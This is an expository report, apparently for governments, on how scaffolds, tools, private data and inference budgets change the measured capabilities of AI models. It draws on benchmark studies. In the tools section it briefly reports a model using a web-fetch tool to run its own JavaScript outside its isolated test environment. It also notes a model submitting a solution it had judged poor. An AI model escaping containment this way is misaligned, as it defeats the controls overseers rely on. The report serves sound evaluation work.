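Software companies put a great deal of work into their coding scaffolds, but in February 2026 METR found no clear evidence that two of them outperform its own. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold, and that of GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe scaffold. To see how far chance could explain the differences, it used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, almost an even split. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favours Triframe, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

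METR's transcripts suggest why the products gained so little. GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its own four-step plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, and nobody did that in METR's tasks. METR also says that its adaptations of the two products were rough, and thinks that extra prompting might moderately improve their results. Giving Claude Code a larger token budget barely changed the result.

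A study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, found similarly small differences in success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen passed 48 percent of the tasks in Goose and 50 percent in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax passed 38 percent in Goose and 46 percent in the other two. With 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks. (Another table in the paper counts slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.)

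OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with either model, a difference that would matter to a verifying state on a fixed budget. But the true ratio is probably lower. The study's figures imply that Goose, running Qwen, used roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or little more than 700 a turn. That is implausibly few for a loop that resends its history on every turn, so Goose's reported total probably leaves some of that history out.

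None of these studies shows how much a score varies when the same model is rerun in the same scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and does not manage its context. In the median case, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13 percent of the 45 hardest tasks, and rerunning the model in the same scaffold altered the same percentage.

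Four of the models also attempted the benchmark's remaining tasks, about 445 of them, which was enough to rule out large differences between scaffolds in most cases. In eight of twelve comparisons, the results excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, so an evaluator using mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, would have measured these models about as well as one using Claude Code, a commercial product.

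Both exceptions involved OpenCode, and they went in opposite directions. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit. On the 45 hard tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A state that had tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

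### The CORE-Bench case

CORE-Bench asks an agent to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in CORE-Agent, the benchmark creators' standard scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported in December 2025 that the same model scored 78 percent when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code.

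The creators also found that they had marked eight correct answers wrong and that one task was impossible. Correcting these errors raised Claude Code's score to 95 percent. The fair comparison of the two scaffolds is 42 percent with 78 percent, because both scores come from the original marking, while the 95 percent also reflects the corrections.

Other models did not gain as much. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44 to 62 percent in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4 from 33 to 47. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The post's two guesses are that Anthropic tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

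Both guesses look a little weaker after the follow-up. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark more thoroughly, removing or repairing tasks that had errors or that agents could solve by a shortcut. The corrected benchmark has 39 tasks, some of them new.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | The developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% (Claude Code) |
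| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% (Codex) |

The gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.5, once a doubling of its score, has shrunk to three tasks. Opus 4.6 did best in the scaffold that had supposedly held Opus 4.5 back. But GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex, so a large effect appeared again with a different model. Some runs used more reasoning than others, and CORE-Agent had a longer time limit, though that should have helped it.

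Nadgir and colleagues found the cause in the transcripts. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 tried to read its answer off a picture of a chart in 56 percent of runs. In Codex, it did so in 1 percent and usually took the number from the program's output. Reading a chart worked well if the original code had run properly, but as a fallback it worked only about half the time. The model could do the task, but CORE-Agent led it to use a worse method.

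A model's score can differ even between releases of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1 scored about 40 percent higher in one release of Codex than in a later one, where it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens. A verifying state that obtained the right scaffold but the wrong release could therefore get a misleading result.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in the corrected benchmark in at least one of the three scaffolds. Part of this is luck, because three scaffolds also give a model three attempts at each task. Still, a verifying state can improve its estimate with little extra effort by counting a task as within reach if the model solves it in any scaffold. This gives a higher lower bound on the model's capability than the score of the best single scaffold.

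### Why the results clash

Some of the largest effects arise because the baseline scaffold barely worked. Liu and Han describe an earlier comparison of five scaffolds in which one scaffold's score rose from 19 to 73 percent when only its connection to the benchmark changed, from a minimal one to a full one. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5 percent before Naptime looks like a similar case, because the model must have had the basic skill to reach 71 percent at its first attempt in a better scaffold.

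Such effects still matter to a verifying state, because its own scaffold may be the weak baseline and it will have no better score for comparison. METR's scaffolds tied with Claude Code and Codex, but they were built by people who had spent years building scaffolds. METR also probably compared each product with the better of its own scaffolds for that model, since its early data suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

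A model's score also depends on how well the scaffold suits it. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less. A verifying state that lacks the scaffold a model was trained on could therefore try several good public ones, get similar scores from all of them, and still underestimate the full system.

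How much the scaffold affects scores also depends on the kind of task. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts in all. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58 percent of the variation in scores, the choice of scaffold for 12 percent, particular pairings of model and scaffold for 12 percent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent. On questions about long patient histories, which do not fit in the context window, scaffolds and pairings together accounted for 40 percent.

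Scaffolds may matter most when a model cannot fit everything into its context at once. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a scaffold and switching off one part at a time. With a limit of about 65,000 input tokens, Qwen3.6-35B completed 44 percent of a set of hospital administration tasks in a web browser. When they switched off the summaries that keep the history short, it completed 5 percent, because the history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. The same change made no difference on clinical calculations, which need much less context.

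*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. In one example, the scores of six leading models span 4.9 points in a standard scaffold, while Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points by moving to Claude Code. In *MedicalHarness*, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold in every group of tasks. But those five models are smaller and less evenly matched than the ones Zhang and colleagues have in mind, so this result does not clearly refute their claim. A verifying state already has the model and wants to know how far its own scaffold falls short, so which of the two affects scores more is a secondary question.

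Finally, a scaffold can add little when a model already solves nearly every task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, collects published coding scores in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 34 to 54 percent across scaffolds. Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, scored 76.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and 77.6 percent in the much more elaborate OpenHands. The gap is probably smaller because the tasks became easy for the newer model, not because scaffolds matter less in general. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 fit this explanation, with a small gap at Level 1 and a large one at Level 2. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's score hardly changed between scaffolds at Level 2, where it had room to improve.

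Governments mostly care about tasks near or beyond the limit of what a model can do, but the reassuring results come largely from tasks well within that limit. Vats and Golev's study included only six security tasks, and none of the three scaffolds passed more than 17 percent of attempts at them. These results provide very little evidence about how a fourth scaffold would perform.

### Scaffolds that software designs

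So far people have written the scaffolds, which limits how many anyone can try. Newer methods let a model write them. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes a typical loop. A worker agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt and diagnoses what went wrong, and a third agent rewrites the worker's prompts, tools and control code. After a set number of rounds, the system keeps the scaffold that scored highest. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) summarises a related method, Meta-Harness, which gives the rewriting agent the code, scores and full records of all earlier scaffolds.

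The gains are moderate, but they are improvements on scaffolds that were already good. Zhang and colleagues report that one such method raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7 to 77.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, which removed about a quarter of its failures without changing the model. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports 80.6 percent on Terminal-Bench for an automatically adapted scaffold running GPT-5.3-Codex, 8.4 points more than Codex, but notes that comparisons with commercial products do not perfectly isolate the scaffold's effect. Some of any such gain can also be luck if the search chooses a scaffold using the same tasks that are used for the final score.

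Small models may gain more from better scaffolds. *CoTrace* (2026) cites work in which optimising the scaffold alone closed much of the performance gap between small models and leading ones. It also cites an argument that good scaffolds are specific to one model. If so, a verifying state could not simply reuse a design that worked well with another model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results, which come from four models and two coding benchmarks.

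Automatic search helps the verifying state by replacing scarce engineers with computing power, but it helps the tested state at least as much. Both can run the same loop on the same weights, but the tested state can run it on the work it wants done and score the results with its own data. The verifying state has to search on substitute tasks and hope that the scaffold it finds also suits the real ones.

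### What a tie between known scaffolds shows about an unseen one

Suppose an evaluator has tried $n$ scaffolds and the owner has tried $m$, and that all of them come from the same pool of designs. Each is then equally likely to be the best of the lot, so the chance that the owner has the best one is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

With $n = 5$ and $m = 50$, this is 91 percent, so the owner will very likely have a better result, whatever the evaluator's five results were.

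The evaluator can use the five results to estimate roughly how much better the owner's best scaffold will be. If the true scores of scaffolds follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 5 lies on average $1.16\sigma$ above the mean and the best of 50 lies $2.25\sigma$ above it. The owner's expected lead is the difference, about $1.1\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the lead is about 2 points, which is too small to worry about, but if $\sigma$ is 10 points, the lead is about 11. A tie among known scaffolds is therefore evidence that the owner's lead is small, because it suggests that $\sigma$ is small for that model and that kind of task.

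The calculation relies on two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that scores across scaffolds follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on their browser tasks in five scaffolds. It completed no tasks in three of them, 3 percent in a fourth, and 26 percent in the fifth, Claude Code. An evaluator who used only the first four would have seen near-perfect agreement and reported that the model could not do the work.

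The other assumption is that the owner uses a scaffold similar to those tested. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and ReAct are all public, and their designers borrow from one another. A tie among them is evidence about features such as to-do lists, subagents and longer prompts, but not about a private scaffold that the developer used in training, or one with tools that no outsider has seen.

An evaluator can at least check how the model failed. Token counts gave a clear clue for GPT-OSS, which used about 100,000 per attempt in Codex, where it gave up almost at once, and 4 million in Claude Code. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, too, scaffolds mostly differed in whether the model delivered an answer. Answer rates differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, but on questions the model answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A better scaffold could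 plausibly fix failures from early stopping, overflowing contexts and rejected tool calls, so a tie between scaffolds that results from such failures is poor evidence of a limit in the model. If the model works through the task in several quite different scaffolds and reaches a wrong answer each time, the limit is more likely to be in the weights, or in information that none of those scaffolds gave it.

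## How tools, search and private data add abilities

A scaffold changes how a model uses the abilities it already has, while a tool can add something the model lacks, such as a document it never read, an exact number, a verdict on a proof, or the means to change a real machine. Many comparisons change the tools and the scaffold together, as Starace's did. A tool's effect is clearest where researchers kept the same model and removed only the tool.

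### One tool call

An example is a model working on a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a small program can check step by step. One of its tools runs Lean code, and the model's context lists that tool's name, purpose and accepted arguments.

The model's draft cites a lemma from Lean's library under a plausible name, and the model outputs a request to run the draft. The scaffold handles this request as Codex's scaffold did in the README job. Lean finds no lemma of that name and prints an error, which the model receives on its next call. The model might then search the library for the correct name.

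The weights produced the draft and the request to test it, but the error message came from Lean. An evaluator who had the weights but no copy of Lean would see the same request and be unable to return the error message.

### Knowledge

Search and retrieval supply facts that were missing from the model's training or that it reproduces badly. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi et al., 2025) measured the effect of search on research-level mathematics problems written by working mathematicians. Many of the problems include follow-up questions that a program can grade. GPT-5 scored 51.9 percent on these questions without tools and 60.3 percent with web search. The benchmark has 129 follow-up questions, so the gain is roughly eleven questions, and luck may explain part of it.

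Anthropic reports a smaller gain for Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, from 60.9 percent without tools to 65.0 percent with web search, page fetching and code. But the exam's questions are written so that a quick internet search won't answer them. Anthropic also blocked sites that discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on one. Search probably helps more with ordinary questions, whose answers are on a web page.

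### Exact computation

With code, a model can measure distances on a chart instead of estimating them. Anthropic tested its models on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 tasks on specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses, first without tools and then with an image-cropping tool and a container that held the image file and standard software libraries. Fable 5.1's score rose from 42.6 to 86.2 percent with the tools. Anthropic also found that working on images with code can cost much less than letting the model reason for longer, so a larger budget is unlikely to explain the gain.

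The table gives scores with and without tools for Fable 5.1 and two earlier Anthropic models. In BenchCAD, the model receives images of a machine part from several angles and writes a program that rebuilds it. The score, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the rebuilt shape and the original. GDP.pdf consists of professional questions about long documents.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
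| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6% → 63.6% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 60.9% → 65.0% |
| Chartography | 29.6% → 83.0% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.437 → 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | 83.4% → 85.5% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 85.4% → 85.1% |

The scores without tools are a poor guide to the scores with tools. On Chartography, 13 points separate the three models without tools, but only about 3 points separate them with tools. On BenchCAD, Opus 5 and Fable 5 score almost the same without tools, but Opus 5 scores far higher with them.

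BenchCAD tests more than computation, because a model with tools can also check its work by rendering its own part and comparing it with the original.

### Checking

The largest gains come from tools that check whether a model's work is correct. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 tasks in which a model receives a textbook theorem with its ordinary proof and has to write a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. Models usually have to write definitions and helper lemmas as well. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 64.3 percent in an agent loop with tools. When each model got one request, with no tools and no chance to revise, they solved 2.6 and 1.3 percent.

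That comparison removes both the tools and the loop. To isolate the effect of the tools, Arnal and colleagues ran another comparison on 72 tasks, in which the models kept the loop, the files and a budget of $200 per task. One tool, the REPL, tests fragments of Lean code, another builds the whole Lean project, and a third, Loogle, searches Lean's library.

| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash, tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks solved |
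|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| All except the REPL | 36 | 45 |
| All except Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| All except the build | 24 | 39 |
| Neither REPL nor build | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Without any way to run Lean, both models went from solving more than half of the tasks to solving almost none. The drop is too large to be luck, because repeated runs with all the tools agreed on 69 of the 72 tasks for each model. The models can correct their errors once Lean reports them but rarely write hundreds of lines without making any, so the drop doesn't mean that the weights lack the mathematics.

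When a tool checks a model's work, its verdict seems to matter more than the explanation that comes with it. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system in which one component proposes steps and the proof checker Lean decides which to keep. The researchers hid Lean's error messages and the rejected attempts from the proposing component, while Lean continued to reject bad steps. Out of a little over 200 theorems, the system proved four fewer with one model and five fewer with another.

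Being able to check work matters outside mathematics too. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write programs that scan source code for a given type of bug. The benchmark counted false positives in 2 of 78 cases with normal feedback, and in 16 of 64 when the agents' test runs returned only a neutral receipt instead of feedback. On a set of 43 tasks, the agents averaged 63 turns without feedback and 45 with it, so they had not given up early.

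How much a tool helps varies by field. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) studies a system that revises its own working methods. Without the ability to run diagnostic tests, the system scored 7.8 points lower on Lean tasks and 26.2 points lower on another set of verification tasks.

### Action

Few published tests compare a model with and without tools that let it act, probably because the result without them is predictable. OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 tasks on a live computer, which the model operates through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Fable 5.1 met every requirement on 41.7 percent of the tasks. Without the mouse and keyboard, even the best model could only describe what it would do and would score close to zero.

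A tool can also do things its owner did not intend. In internal testing, Anthropic gave a model a tool for fetching web pages that accepted any address. It found that a model could use the tool to pass its own JavaScript to public web services, which ran the code outside the test's isolated environment and could make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. A verifying state that received a one-line description of each of a foreign system's tools could easily miss unintended uses like this one.

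### Tools that do nothing, or do harm

Schmitt and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a code interpreter. With code alone, it scored 50.3 percent, slightly below its score with no tools. With both code and web search, it scored 50.4 percent, about 10 points below its score with search alone. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 treated mathematical questions as programming tasks whenever it could, and reasoned less well as a result.

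Some other models made better use of tools. With the benchmark's full set, which adds a shell and the mathematics package SageMath, Grok-4 improved from 43.1 to 57.5 percent and GPT-5.2 from 63.1 to 73.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly, from 40.4 to 39.5. The value of a tool therefore depends on the model and has to be measured for each one.

Sometimes there is little left for tools to add. On 49 research-level problems from ArXivMath, tools raised Claude Mythos 5.1's score from 91.3 to 93.9 percent, which is five more correct answers in 196 attempts. Fable 5.1's scores on GDP.pdf were the same, within noise, with and without tools. Search can also waste a model's inference budget. *FormalProofBench* (2026) found that models repeatedly searched Lean's library for lemmas that do not exist.

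An evaluator who turns on every tool may record less than the model's best performance. Four tools give 16 possible combinations, and the highest score among them, adjusted for the luck of picking the best of 16, is a better lower bound on what the model can do than the score with all four tools.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether 8 points in mathematics is more than 0.4 on machine parts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements. Suppose a model trained with computing power $C$ reaches some score with a tool. Let $C'$ be the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is

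$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion weights. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translation system. Training the original model took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, which had no tools, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those tests

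$$\text{CEG} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 20.$$

The fine-tuning used about 262 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to roughly $10^{19}$ operations, or around 0.1 percent of the original training compute. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it could call a translator, so its gain there was 1.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and other techniques. Most had a gain above 5 on a relevant benchmark, and many were above 20. A summary by the research group Epoch AI gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Many techniques added nothing to the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by about 100.

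These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other papers. Their definition assumes that developers trained every model as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3 was trained on little text for its size by later standards. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less computing power than GPT-3 used.

The models are also old, mostly from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since built several of the techniques into ordinary training. Current models write out their reasoning without a special prompt and are trained to request tools, so they already have much of what Toolformer's fine-tuning added. The tools themselves, such as a calculator or search engine, still have to be supplied separately. Opus 5 with tools scored 83.0 percent on Chartography, while the newer Fable 5.1 without them scored 42.6 percent. In principle, this comparison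 would give a compute-equivalent gain for 2026, but developers now rarely publish how much computing power they used in training.

The measure does not work for tools that let a model act. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system in which GPT-4 sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. No amount of extra training would let a model move liquid without a robot, so $C'$ does not exist.

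The measure is still a reason for caution in judging a state's AI by the computing power used to train it. With the right tool, a modest model can match, in some narrow field, one trained with twenty times as much computing power, and that field may be the one that matters. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches the level that looks dangerous, because later techniques may bring it to that level.

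### What a state can attach to the same weights

A state has tools that no company sells. Its archives may hold decades of classified test reports, and its laboratories may have simulators corrected against unpublished measurements. Its intelligence services may keep a list of software flaws unknown to the manufacturers. The state may also have specialised models, trained on any of this data, that a general model could call as tools.

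None of these things changes the general model's weights, so two copies of a weights file can be identical even if only one runs beside such an archive. Traces appear in the weights only if the owner trains the model on the data or trains it to use the tool. An evaluator might then get a useful clue from seeing the model request a tool that isn't there, though a careful owner could withhold that version.

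There is almost no public evidence on such systems, so the argument relies on an analogy with ordinary tools. The analogy suggests that an archive's size matters less than whether it contains the right document in usable form. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests research agents, normally on a collection of about 100,000 documents. It reports that enlarging the collection to almost 9.8 million did not improve accuracy for agents that searched by similarity of meaning, and one model's accuracy fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent. The added documents were general web pages, which mostly gave the agents more to sift through.

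The format of documents also affects how well a model can use them. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Mythos 5 scored 67.1 percent when Anthropic supplied the bulletins as extracted text. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, scored 57.9 percent when the company Databricks had it read them as images. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a ministry that has digitised and indexed its records will probably get more from a model than one that has only scans.

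An evaluator can reproduce some of these tools and not others:

| Owner's tool | What an evaluator can use instead | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, code interpreter, web search, proof checker | The same or an equivalent tool | Little, if the evaluator sets it up well |
| Private simulator | A simulator built from published equations | Corrections from secret measurements |
| Classified archive | The evaluator's own records on the subject | Facts that only the owner knows |
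| Unpublished software flaws | Flaws the evaluator knows, or has planted in test software | The owner's actual list |
| Specialised model | The best public model in the field | What it learned from private data |
| Laboratory or network access | A test laboratory or a copy of a network | Equipment and access the owner already has |

Some of this capability comes from the state rather than its AI. A government that already knows of an exploitable flaw in a rival's software can use it without any model. The AI adds capability when it exploits the flaw faster or combines it with other flaws in a way the government's own staff would not have managed.

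### How far a substitute narrows the gap

Let $t$ be the owner's tool, $t'$ the evaluator's substitute and $t_0$ no tool at all. With the same weights, scaffold and budget, the share of the gap that the substitute closes is

$$\frac{C(w,s,t',b) - C(w,s,t_0,b)}{C(w,s,t,b) - C(w,s,t_0,b)}.$$

The table from Arnal and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of the tools' benefit an evaluator would measure with only one way of running Lean, if the owner had both. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 tasks with neither tool, 39 with only the REPL, and an average of 43.3 with both, so the REPL alone closed 89 percent of the gap between having neither tool and having both. For Gemini, it closed 63 percent. The build alone closed about 100 percent of the gap for Sol and 96 percent for Gemini.

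*h1* (2026) found a similar overlap in another theorem-proving system, where either a single search tool or the REPL alone gave most of the benefit of the full set of tools. An evaluator may not need exact copies of the owner's tools if other tools can do the same job.

A strong model can build part of the substitute itself. *JustGoal* (2026) had models write fast programs for graphics chips, along with their own tests of numerical accuracy. The stronger model's tests came close to the pass rate of a strict external test, but some programs that passed them still failed an independent retest.

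A badly configured substitute search tool, however, can hide much of a model's ability. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) gave a small open-weight model a standard keyword search over long documents. Adjusting the search formula's settings for long documents raised the model's accuracy by 71 percent of its earlier score. The best kind of search also differs between document collections. *SAGE* (2026) found that keyword search beat search by meaning on its scientific questions, the reverse of the result in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Stronger models seem to depend less on the choice. An evaluator can avoid the largest underestimates by trying several search tools.

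These results are encouraging, but they concern tools that draw on the same information. The REPL and the build both run Lean, and a better search setting finds documents that were already in the collection. A substitute for a classified archive may contain none of the facts that make the archive valuable, and tuning can't supply them. The verifying state also can't calculate what share of the gap it has closed, because the formula requires a score with the owner's tool.

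The verifying state can test how well the model would use facts from private records. It could write an archive about a fictional aircraft, spread the answer to a design problem across several reports, and measure how often the model finds and combines the pieces. If the model nearly always succeeds, the state should assume that it would do the same with real records. The test can't show what the real records contain, so the state would have to learn that through intelligence work.

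The verifying state can also give the model a tool's result instead of the tool. Suppose one step of an engineering task would need a private simulator. The evaluator gives the model the correct output for that step and lets it continue. If the model still fails consistently, a better simulator for that step is unlikely to make it succeed. Even without access to the simulator, this gives a conditional bound on how much it would help, though it might also allow a different route to the solution. The evaluator has to know the correct output in advance, which is least likely on the subjects that a rival guards most closely.

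## Experiments that raise the inference budget

The inference budget is the easiest part of the full system to reproduce, because a verifying state can buy more compute but can't copy a rival's private archive. Experiments that vary the budget while keeping the weights, scaffold and tools fixed measure how much a test misses by stopping early. In some of them, performance levels off as the budget grows, but this may reflect the limits of the scaffold or tools rather than of the model itself.

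Interest in raising the inference budget grew in 2024, when Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that extra inference compute, used well, can improve results more than using a larger model. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) reports that with repeated sampling, an older method, the share of problems solved by at least one sample often rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, over a ten-thousandfold range.

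### Twelve models and seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, with data on 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of the models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, attempted five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, and HealthBench (medical conversations that a model grades against criteria written by physicians). Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct and five without.

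The other two benchmarks came from earlier AISI work on cybersecurity. Ten models attempted a set of 71 short challenges, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The budgets were 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the short cyber challenges and 100 million on The Last Ones. In the main experiment, all the models used the same ReAct scaffold with compaction. To save tokens, the scaffold ended an attempt when a second model judged three consecutive submissions equivalent. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve.

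Published scores seldom allow this kind of analysis. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 did not state a token limit.

### Building a capability curve

For each attempt $i$, let $s_i$ be the best score it ever reaches and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. On most of the benchmarks $s_i$ is 1 if any submission is correct and 0 otherwise. The curve for one attempt is

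$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \kappa_i \\ s_i & \text{if } t \ge \kappa_i, \end{cases}$$

and the capability curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all attempts. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, finds the answer after 200,000 tokens, 3 million tokens and 8 million tokens, and fails twice. Its curve is zero at first, then steps up to 20, 40 and 60 percent at those three points. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget, though the model might have worked differently if it had known that its budget was small.

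A curve built this way can never fall, because an attempt still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. The curve therefore describes a system whose owner can recognise a correct answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in attempts made without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

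To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If $y$ is the score in percentage points, the rate of improvement at the cap is

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

They call the remaining growth weak if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

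This is a strict threshold for such small samples. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts each, each late success adds 0.2 points, so two in 500 attempts are enough to turn a plateau into a rising curve. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so a single late success was enough. A verifying state therefore learns little from the label "plateau" unless it also knows the number of attempts.

### Where extra tokens helped

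For each main benchmark, the table compares the usual budget (or the top of the range where published budgets vary) with the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. The gains are averages over the six models. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
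|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's total gain was about as small as those of SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but its usual budget was already large and the test raised it by only about 40 percent. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench is the exception, with almost no gain from a budget 625 times as large.

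The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the 11.7-point gain is between one and two problems out of 12, and the gain varied widely between models. The usual token budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are estimates, because those benchmarks limit time or turns, and McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert the limits into tokens.

AISI's blog post on the same research gives a much larger figure for software, a gain of about 25 percent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The post measures the gain from 1 million tokens, while the paper measures it from 7.3 million and 16 million, by which point the models had already made most of their gains. The post's percentages are also probably relative to the starting score. It reports a gain of 22 percent for mathematics and academic questions, but scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose by no more than 12 points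 in the paper's comparison. Both figures for software can be right, but the larger one is more relevant to an evaluator who normally stops at 1 million tokens.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success didn't count. On the five main benchmarks and the short cyber challenges, newer models unlocked more tasks and, except on HealthBench, solved their unlocked tasks more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent. AISI found that newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

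An inference budget that was more than enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. A verifying state that keeps the same budget to make its results comparable over time will tend to underestimate the newest models most.

### What feedback and fresh attempts add

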